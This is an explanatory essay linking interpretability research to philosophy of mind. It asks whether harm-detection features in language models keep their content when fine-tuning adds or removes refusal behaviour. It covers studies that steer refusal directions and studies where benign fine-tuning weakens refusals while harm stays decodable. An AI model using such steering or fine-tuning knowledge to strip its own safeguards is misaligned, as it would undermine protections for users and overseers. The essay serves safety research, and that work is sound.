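# Does a feature's content change when its downstream use changes?

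## What does it mean for a feature to have content and a use?

Researchers who study the inside of language models describe much of what they find there as features. A feature is a recurring pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of representation, and they usually give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "error in code". The label is a claim about the feature's content, meaning what the pattern represents. A feature also has a downstream use, meaning what later parts of the network do in response to it, and training can change that use. For example, a model that has learned from text to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may later learn to refuse the harmful ones, and a feature that once affected only predictions about text may come to trigger refusals. Whether the feature still represents the same thing depends partly on how the network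 works and partly on what gives an inner state its content, which philosophers of mind have disagreed about for decades.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the numbers, and the activations can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all.

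Single numbers in the list often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for meaningful directions instead. The working assumption, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out in a survey of the field, is that the activation vector h is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each w is a direction, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding property is present in the input. The number of features, d, can exceed the number of dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two rare features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A mechanism that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both features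 occur and cancel out. The best linear mechanism recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. So even the information that can be recovered from an activation depends on the mechanism that reads it.

Researchers have to estimate a trained network's features because no list of them exists. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each number is the strength of one candidate feature, computed as ReLU(u·h + b), where h is the activation vector, u and b are learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. To rebuild the vector, the autoencoder multiplies each candidate's fixed direction by its strength and adds the results. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength,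 so the autoencoder learns to use few active candidates.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million candidates. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One candidate responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Still, a candidate is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one, because the rebuilt vectors are incomplete and an autoencoder sometimes splits one feature into several, as Shi and colleagues document.

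### Two stages of training

Activations change with every input, but the weights, which determine how each layer transforms what it receives, stay fixed until someone trains the network further. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for doing harm. Fine-tuning is training after pretraining, which can, for example, turn a text predictor into a chat model that answers some questions and declines others.

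Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that pretraining and fine-tuning generally have different objectives. This makes it harder to say what a component of the finished model is for. Fine-tuning can also alter weights before a feature, after it, or both. Changes before it can shift the feature's firing conditions (the inputs that make it active), and changes after it can shift its use.

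### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. To find out whether a layer carries information about harmfulness, a researcher labels a collection of requests as harmful or harmless, records the layer's activations on each, trains the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. Harding spells out why success means something. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is

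I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows h. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, cannot fall below H(Z | h). A low error therefore puts a floor under the information that the activations carry.

Reading a property with a linear probe doesn't show that the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues note that linear probes can read a broad range of input properties even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To learn how a network uses information, one has to intervene on the network.

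Steering is the standard intervention: researchers change the activations while the model runs, by adding a direction or holding a feature at a chosen value, and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one direction to a chat model's activations led it to refuse harmless instructions. A direction whose strength controls refusals in this way is a refusal direction. (Values far above the normal range do raise a worry, since they show what the network can do with a signal, which may differ from what it ordinarily does.)

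Removing a signal can also show how much a model depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleting a single neuron that responds to French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both models' neurons detect French, but the larger model hardly depends on its neuron.

Templeton and colleagues wanted two kinds of evidence before they trusted a label: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature has a relevant effect on behaviour. One feature passed both tests. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising it to three times its maximum while the model processed correct code made the model output an invented error message.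 Pushing it strongly negative on faulty code led the model to give the result that the code would have produced without the bug. The label "error in code" fits both the inputs that activate the feature and its effects on the output.

For many features, the input they respond to and the output they promote match less closely. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and how intelligibly they affect the output, and found that the same feature rarely scores high on both. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes features that respond to one concept and promote a related but different one. One responds to text about eligibility for programs and promotes words such as "apply" and "file", so it could be labeled "eligibility" or "time to apply". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric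 Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining the two kinds of description gives better results on tests of either kind, but a fuller description of a feature's causes and effects still leaves open which of them belong to its content. This matters for labeling because, if content depends on use, a label that was right before fine-tuning can be wrong afterwards even though the feature responds to the same inputs.

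### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability, collects passages from well-known papers in which features are sometimes parts of a network, connected by weights, and sometimes properties of an image, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers avoid this confusion by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. With a street map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is the layout of the streets. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend that interpretability researchers make the same distinction.

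A feature, in the sense of a pattern of activations, is a vehicle, meaning something that can carry content. The harm feature, for example, is active mostly when the text or request is harmful. It is named for when it is active, which doesn't settle what it represents. It might represent that a request is harmful, that the text contains the vocabulary of crime and violence, or that a refusal is called for. It might also represent nothing and merely correlate with harm.

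The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes what makes a state a representation at all from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Machine learning practitioners answer the first question very loosely, calling almost any intermediate activation a representation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, consider this harmless for engineering but risky when someone draws conclusions about what a model represents in the world.

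Stricter accounts also consider how a state is used. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) offers four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. If someone uses a map of Toronto only to mop up spilled milk, the map's effect has nothing to do with the information on it.

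Use could matter to one of the encyclopedia's two questions and not to the other. Someone might hold that a state needs some downstream use to represent anything, but that the particular use doesn't affect what it represents. On this view, disconnecting a feature from the rest of the network could remove its content, while redirecting it from one task to another would leave its content the same.

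### The possibility of error

Philosophers commonly test whether a state represents something by asking whether it could misrepresent, that is, occur when what it represents is not the case. A belief that today is sunny is false on days that are not sunny, and a state that could not be false in this way would not be that belief. Indication is a reliable correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, and it does not allow for misrepresentation. Smoke produced by something other than a fire does not misrepresent the presence of a fire.

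Errors have causes too, which is a problem for any simple account of content. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it, and a small fox at dusk produces in someone the state that cats usually produce. Then the state represents "cat or small fox", and there was no error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give a version from neuroscience. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. The statistics alone support the content "face or face-like object". The area's response to an outlet counts as a mistake only if we assume that the area has some task, such as finding other people.

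Yetman disagrees with making error a criterion of representation. A map that gets Toronto's highways right and everything else wrong works perfectly well for a driver who stays on the highways, so accuracy and success are not as closely linked as the usual argument for the criterion requires. This counts against using error to test whether something represents. But the objection assumes that the map gets the side streets wrong, and therefore that it has content by which we can judge its accuracy. Any account of content has to supply such a standard.

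Suppose the harm feature becomes active when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. If its content is "this request is harmful", the feature has misrepresented the request. If its content is "this text contains violent words", the feature is correct, and any fault lies in how the rest of the model responds to it. The activations are the same under both descriptions, but someone trying to repair the model would want to know which one is right.

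### One harm feature, four changes

Training could change the harm feature or its surroundings in several ways, which we can separate into four simplified cases. Each case assumes that we can identify the same feature before and after the change, which takes some work in a real network.

| Case | Firing conditions | Downstream use |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired | Unchanged | Later layers that already responded to the feature now respond by producing refusals |
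| Retuned | Shifted: the feature is active on a different range of inputs | Unchanged |
| New reader | Unchanged | Fine-tuning builds a separate refusal signal that takes the feature as input |
| Disconnected | Unchanged | The feature still fires but no longer leads to refusal |

Rewired and New reader are easy to confuse because in both, a harmful request activates the feature and the model then refuses. In Rewired, the feature's existing outgoing connections acquire a new effect. In New reader, those connections keep their old effects, and a second vehicle appears further along, whose content is a separate question. Some real models may be closer to New reader. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a model in which harm detection lies along a direction in the middle layers, and the writing of refusals lies along a nearly perpendicular direction in late layers.

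The Retuned case would occur if, say, the fine-tuning examples treated questions about drug doses as harmful and the feature began to respond to them. In the Disconnected case, someone takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains the refusals away, or blocks the path from the feature to them. The feature still detects harmful requests but no longer triggers refusals. Actual fine-tuning may well combine several of these changes, but a theory of content should at least imply whether the feature's content changes when only one of them occurs.

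Williams and colleagues ask whether the content of a direction in activation space depends on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. The main families of theory differ on this question. According to causal theories, a state represents what causes it or reliably correlates with it under suitable conditions. According to teleosemantic theories, content depends on function, which usually means the effects for which evolution or learning selected or retained the state or the mechanisms that produce and use it. According to functional-role theories, content depends on the whole pattern of a state's causes, effects and links to other states.

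## What happens to harm detection when a model is trained to refuse?

After *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identified the refusal direction, researchers often assumed that it also represents harmfulness. The two are hard to tell apart in a chat model that works well, because it refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. The usual way to find the direction is to subtract the average activation over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones. In such a model, these averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the resulting direction could represent either.

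*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the harmless requests that chat models refuse and the harmful ones they answer.

### Two positions in the prompt

The software around a chat model adds a template to each request, a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Activations at any token can draw on all the text before it, so the whole request is available both at the request's last token and at the template's last token, where the model computes the first word of its answer. Zhao and colleagues compared these two positions because they had noticed that the template tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses.

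At each position, the researchers located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning the harmful requests it answered and the harmless requests it refused. At the request's last token, the harmful requests it answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and the harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the template's last token the reverse was true, so the mistakes were grouped by whether the model refused. The request's last token was the only position they examined where the mistakes were grouped by harmfulness.

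Subtracting the average activations at the request's last token gives a harm direction. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A model's activations can therefore change a great deal along one direction while hardly changing along the other. The researchers also report, in a forum post about the paper, that the harm direction varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does.

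When Zhao and colleagues added either direction to the activations on harmless requests, the model nevertheless refused them. We would expect this if a harm signal leads to a refusal signal, but also if both directions were refusal signals. We therefore can't determine what the harm direction does by counting refusals.

### The reply-inversion task

To separate the two possibilities, Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion task, in which recognizing harm and refusing lead to different words. A harmful request ordinarily gets a negative reply ("Sorry, I cannot"), but in this task it calls for an affirmative one. The researchers put the request into a sentence about what a user wants to do, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

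Without steering, the model answers "No" about making a cake and "Certainly" about making a bomb. Adding the harm direction while the model processes the cake question changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". Subtracting the harm direction changes the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No".

The refusal direction seems to affect the words of the answer more strongly than it affects the model's assessment of the request, if it affects that assessment at all. Adding the direction in the bomb example also produces "No", so the model answers that a request for a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harmfulness should have made "Certainly" more likely. This result counts against the possibility that the direction made the cake seem more harmful but its push toward negative words hid the change.

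A reader of the forum post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, so the direction had failed to produce a real refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may cause refusal in a shallow way, by eliciting tokens whose negative meaning depends on context. This is a fair answer, but it means that the name of the best-studied direction in this literature describes one of its effects and may not describe what it represents.

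The result for the harm direction is less secure than the examples suggest. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) ran the task on other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but when Reblitz-Richardson added a control that steered by the same amount along random directions, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore good but partial for some models, and missing for at least one widely used model.

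Where the evidence holds, it fits the New reader case better than the Rewired case. The model has a harm signal at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, a separate refusal signal that the harm signal can trigger. But Zhao and colleagues studied finished chat models, so their results can't establish which signal developed first during training. One way to find out is to train the refusals away and see what is left. Another is to look at the model before it learned to refuse.

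### When a model stops refusing

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed what they call the model's internal belief of harmfulness. Although the models complied, their activations at the end of the request still grouped harmful requests together.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Developers often fine-tune chat models on ordinary material, such as programming tasks, which can weaken the models' refusals. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

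For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, at the request's last token and at the template's last token. They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A new probe would show only that information about harm exists somewhere in the activations. The frozen probe tests whether it is still laid out in the way it was before. The researchers measured how well a probe separates the requests by

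d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original model's. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost.

At the request's last token, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models whose refusals had weakened, the activations at this token had typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but this movement barely affected the probe. At the template's last token, the median ratio was 0.87 in models that kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. Across all the models, this ratio was lower the more compliance had risen (rank correlation −0.87).

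The same pattern appears among requests to a single model. The scores here are scaled so that the original model averages 0 on harmless requests and 1 on harmful ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, harmful requests that the model complied with had a median score of 0.95 at the end of the request and 0.39 at the end of the template. Harmful requests that it still refused were at 0.62 at the end of the template.

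Some of this change is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers, and answers start at the template's last token, so we should expect activations there to shift. As a control, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for whether a request is longer than usual. At the template's last token, its score fell to 0.72 in models that still refused and to 0.58 in models whose refusal weakened. The harm probe lost less than the length probe in the first group and much more in the second, which suggests that harm detection is specifically linked to refusal, beyond the general shift in activations.

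The conclusion depends on where a researcher applies the probe. Someone who applied the frozen probe only at the end of the template would conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's detection of harm, which looks like Retuned. At the end of the request, detection is intact but the refusals are gone, which looks like Disconnected. Another result from Cao and colleagues helps to choose between these descriptions. They applied the original models' probes to harmless prompts that other researchers had written to look harmful. Chat models tend to refuse these prompts. The probe at the end of the template flagged 47–83% of them, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1–6%. So the activations at the end of the template seem to track the model's inclination to refuse, and losing them doesn't mean the model has lost its detection of harm.

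"Disconnected" best describes these models, with some reservations. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Their probes also did worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, even in the original models. On those requests, the median ratio at the end of the request fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened.

### Before the model learned to refuse

Models can detect harmful requests before they are trained to refuse them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions, and finds that a probe can already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained models. Detection also comes before refusal within a single response. In six Qwen models that reason before they answer, harmfulness stays readable throughout the reasoning, while a strong refusal signal appears only when the answer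 starts. It is still unclear where the refusal signal comes from.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that chat training reuses features that already exist. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of pretrained models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders rebuilt the chat models' activations almost as well, with a loss of roughly 7 to 9% on their measure. Yet on tokens where the two versions' activations clearly differed, the versions shared only 10 to 50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues infer that the change from fine-tuning is mostly in when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

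They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features, they calculated how much more active it is on harmful requests than on harmless ones, in both the pretrained model and the chat model. They kept the top 64 features from each model, and only 5 were on both lists.

Next, they combined each set of 64 to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The chat model's set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, and the pretrained model's set reached 0.34. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat model's set to the activations on harmless requests made the chat model refuse about half of them. The direction rebuilt from the pretrained model's set produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

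So features that did not respond especially strongly to harm before chat training respond to it afterwards, and they help cause refusals. This counts as Retuned, although these features were not harm features to begin with. The size of the change is uncertain, because a feature could get onto the list of 64 by rising only a few places. Galichin and colleagues also measured the two models at different tokens, which may account for part of the difference. They used the last token of the chat template in the chat model and a line break in the pretrained model, which has no template.

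### A new refusal signal in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson reached a different conclusion by following one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. The model's developers have released copies saved at many stages, so researchers can track how a direction forms.

The study tracks a moral subspace, meaning a few directions and all their combinations. Reblitz-Richardson obtained the directions from three collections of stories and everyday judgements, by subtracting average activations on morally neutral text from those on morally loaded text. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace had a cosine of 0.869 with its final pretrained version, and by the end the cosine was 0.999. The first stage of fine-tuning rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages left it there. A probe could identify moral content perfectly at all 25 stages.

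The pretrained model has a real but weak precursor of the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson computed it from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was 0.155, while 95% of random directions with matching statistics scored below 0.070. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 copies of the model saved late in pretraining, so the precursor wasn't moving toward the refusal direction. Noise is unlikely to explain the low similarity, because estimates from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly.

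The harm direction only partly overlaps with the moral subspace, so the subspace's stability is indirect evidence about harm detection. The rotation also complicates the four cases. If a direction turns by 40 degrees and a new probe works as well as the old one did, the information has survived, but whether the vehicle has survived depends on when we count two directions as the same vehicle.

### What the refusal signal depends on

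To find out which inputs the new signal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used an interchange test on 42 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair are worded alike but differ in harmfulness. One might ask for help embezzling an employer's funds, and the other for help managing them honestly.

The model processes both requests. Reblitz-Richardson then runs it again on one of them, but replaces activity at the token where the model decides how to answer with activity from the twin. If the refusal signal changes, it depends on something that differs between the twins. The same swap can also change a signal for moral judgement, which shows whether the model is about to approve or disapprove. By restricting the swap to k directions from the moral subspace, one can ask how much of the effect those directions carry:

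R(k) = change when only k directions are swapped / change when everything is swapped

For moral judgement, R rose from 0.05 with one direction to 0.46 with three, 0.59 with eight and 0.66 with sixteen. For refusal, R rose from 0.03 with one direction to 0.27 with three, then levelled off at 0.22 with eight and 0.24 with sixteen. Swapping the harm direction alone gave 0.33. On this evidence, OLMo-3's refusal signal depends on harm and very little on the model's other moral information, although about three-quarters of what moves the signal lies outside the moral directions.

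The two curves look clearly different, but the statistical evidence for a difference is weaker. A related comparison of judgement with refusal gave a difference of 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. In one of the study's tests, OLMo-3 refuses only about 17% of even the most severe requests, so the interchange results describe an internal signal that the model often doesn't act on.

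Other models gave different results:

| Model | Refusal: moral directions | Judgement: moral directions | Refusal: harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, refusal depends on moral information about as broadly as judgement does. Interfering with Llama's refusal direction also lowered the accuracy of its moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, while in OLMo-3 the same intervention lowered it from 0.75 to 0.73. Qwen is somewhere between the two, and with 19 pairs Reblitz-Richardson counts it as undecided. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before answering, is only correlational. During its reasoning, the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

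A harm feature that triggers refusals by itself has a different downstream use from a harm feature that is one of many moral inputs to refusal, even if both respond to exactly the same requests.

### Repurposed or newly built?

Galichin and colleagues report that chat training repurposes old features, and Reblitz-Richardson reports that it builds a new refusal signal. Both findings could be true of a single model, because the researchers counted different things. They also studied different models, so Gemma and OLMo-3 may have learned to refuse in different ways.

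Suppose a pretrained model has two features with perpendicular directions, a and b. Harmful requests activate a, and apologies activate b. Chat training then changes the earlier layers so that harmful requests activate b instead at the token where the answer starts. Reblitz-Richardson's method compares the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests before and after training. That difference is a before training and b afterwards, so the cosine is 0 and the refusal signal counts as new. Under Galichin and colleagues' method, b matches a feature in an autoencoder trained on the pretrained model, so the signal counts as an old feature that has drifted. In this example, training added the connection between harm and b.

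The results from Gemma fit this picture fairly well. The features that best distinguished harmful requests before chat training were mostly different from those that did so afterwards, and they reconstructed the refusal direction poorly. A low cosine similarity like the one Reblitz-Richardson found would not be surprising in such a model.

Some evidence also suggests that a direction like b can produce refusals before chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models refuse some requests, and that in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B the refusal direction taken from the chat model also induces refusals in the pretrained model. If so, the later layers could already respond to the direction, and chat training mainly had to make harmful requests activate it. This would change when the feature fires but not how later layers use it.

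However, the reconstruction in Gemma is far from complete. The version rebuilt from the chat model's 64 features has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captures only about 26% (0.51²) of that direction's squared length. The rest could consist of many weaker old features, errors in the autoencoder, or something that chat training created. The rebuilt direction's effect on refusals shows that the captured part matters, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from something new.

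### A general feature for harmful requests

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic describe harm detection in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines features predating refusal training with newer ones. They trained a more interpretable substitute for some of the model's components and traced how the substitute's features affect one another. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. These feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are active on many kinds of harmful request, typically when a user makes one in a conversation. The general features in turn feed into features that promote refusal.

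An intervention supports the connection. In one conversation, the model had written the word "bomb" but had not yet refused. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly activated a feature representing bomb-making at that word, harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Activating features that respond to bombs in general had much less effect, raising the probability of refusal to 6% at most. So the general harmful-request features seem to require a request for something dangerous, not just a dangerous topic.

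Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects these so that they activate general harm features. Part of their evidence is that their feature-finding method found very few refusal features when trained on pretraining text alone. This evidence is limited because such a method tends to find what is common in its training text. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on a pretrained model, but with chat data, could approximate refusal directions. The features may already have been in the pretrained model but seldom active on ordinary text.

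If the hypothesis is right, "the harm feature" refers to two kinds of feature with different histories. The features for particular dangers existed before refusal training and kept roughly the same firing conditions, but gained a new downstream use, so we can ask whether their content changed. The general harmful-request feature formed along with its role in refusal. Because it has no earlier content to compare with, we can ask only what it represented from the start.

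## Does content stay the same if the feature still responds to the same things?

Causal theories of content imply that the features for particular dangers still represent what they did before refusal training, because new downstream effects don't change what activates a feature.

### From causes to information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current versions of this idea to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A photograph is of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be what makes it a photograph of her, since it may look just as much like her identical twin, Trudy.

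Fodor called the simplest form of the idea the crude causal theory. As Cummins (1989) states it in *Covariance II*, each occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol in general expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur. On this theory, the harm feature would represent harmfulness if harmful requests reliably activate it.

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske made the idea more exact by turning from causes to information. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

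P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left if, given its reading, there must be some. The connection also has to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because a change in the other room wouldn't affect the reading. This requirement matters in large networks. Landau and Keren describe a recent proof that chance correlations between activations and outside properties multiply as models grow, so someone who searches millions of features may find one that correlates with harm only by accident.

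Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a request is harmful and 0.91 probable that it is in English, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying their combination. Second, information could be lost along a chain even if every link met the threshold. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary, since nobody can know that a ball is red merely because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. This is the strictest form of indication, and it rules out false information.

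Neither the crude theory nor Dretske's definition mentions a signal's effects. Dretske contrasts this approach with one on which a belief's content depends largely on the output it produces. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* attributes a similar point to Ruth Millikan, that whether a sign carries information depends on how it was produced, not on its effects. On these accounts, the harm feature keeps its content in Rewired and Disconnected, where training alters only what follows the feature. In Retuned, the feature's content changes because its causes change.

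In New reader, the harm feature keeps its content, and the new refusal signal gets its own content from whatever activates it. Dretske holds that perfect copying loses no information, so if the refusal signal copied the harm feature perfectly, it would carry all the same information about harm. On a purely causal theory, the two signals would then have the same content, even though only the refusal signal produces refusals directly.

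The verdict on Disconnected is the hardest to accept. Williams and colleagues say the usual working notion of a feature requires that a model's internals correspond to an external condition and that the model use this correspondence in some task. A feature that nothing reads meets only the first requirement. A causal theorist can accept the second requirement, as long as use decides only whether the feature represents anything.

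### How much does the feature indicate?

An invented example shows what these theories measure. A researcher tests a harm feature on 1,000 requests, 200 of them harmful:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

When the feature is active, the probability that the request is harmful is 180/220, or about 0.82. The mutual information between harmfulness and the feature's state tells us how much information the feature carries on average. With 20% of requests harmful, the starting uncertainty is 0.722 bits. It is 0.684 bits when the feature is active and 0.172 bits when it is inactive, so

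I = 0.722 − (0.22 × 0.684 + 0.78 × 0.172) ≈ 0.44 bits

The calculation uses nothing from later layers, so the result is about 0.44 bits whether the model refuses all 220 requests, answers them or doesn't use the feature.

Suppose instead that only 1% of requests are harmful, and that the feature is still active on 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 requests, it is active on 900 harmful and 4,950 harmless ones. The probability that a request is harmful when the feature is active falls to 900/5,850, or about 0.15, and the information falls to about 0.03 bits. Part of the drop occurs because there is less uncertainty to remove when harm is rare. But the feature also removes a smaller share of that uncertainty, 41% instead of 61%.

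The amount of information a feature carries depends on which inputs we count, and fine-tuning changes those inputs. In pretraining a model processes web pages, books and code, while a chat model processes requests from users. So a feature could lose most of its information about harm without any change in the network.

A causal theorist might rely on the rates of 90% and 5% instead, since these stayed the same. But the 5% rate is an average over many kinds of harmless request. Suppose the 40 false alarms were all questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a frozen process, and that no other harmless requests were worded that way. Programmers might ask four times as many of these questions, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 20%. With 200 harmful requests per 1,000, the probability that a request is harmful when the feature is active would then be 0.53.

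Dretske's partial answer is that averages measure how much information a channel carries, not which information. To determine content, he looks at the particular signal and holds certain background conditions fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, for example, but we ignore this possibility when we ask what the needle indicates. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element". This choice seldom matters for a voltmeter, but it determines whether the harm feature carries the information that a request is harmful. The strict definition requires a probability of 1, so at 0.82 the feature doesn't carry that information. We can raise the probability to 1 either by excluding the alarmingly worded questions from the population or by widening the content to include them.

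### Harmful, or alarmingly worded?

If we widen the content to "harmful or alarmingly worded", 240 requests qualify. The feature is active on 220 of them and on nothing else, so when it is active, the probability that the request has the wider property is 1. The feature carries 0.66 bits about that property, compared with 0.44 about harm. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, made the general point against Dretske that a symbol always correlates better with the disjunction of its causes than with any one of them. If correlation determines content, then the feature's content is the disjunction, and the 40 false alarms were correct.

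We could go further and define the feature's content as the complete list of inputs that activate it. That description would never be wrong, but even a small shift in which inputs activate the feature would change its content. Fine-tuning almost always causes small shifts, so a causal theory needs a criterion for which ones matter.

Real classifiers make mistakes like these. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained harmfulness probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The probes misclassified 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased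 them, the figure rose to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and a style of instruction instead of harmfulness.

This doesn't show that the models' own features have the wider content. Researchers train a probe on examples they choose, and its mistakes may come from those examples. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on prompts from the same collections, so the wording alone was nearly enough to classify them. Cao and colleagues' probe at the end of the request rarely made this kind of mistake, so the result also depends on how and where researchers probe.

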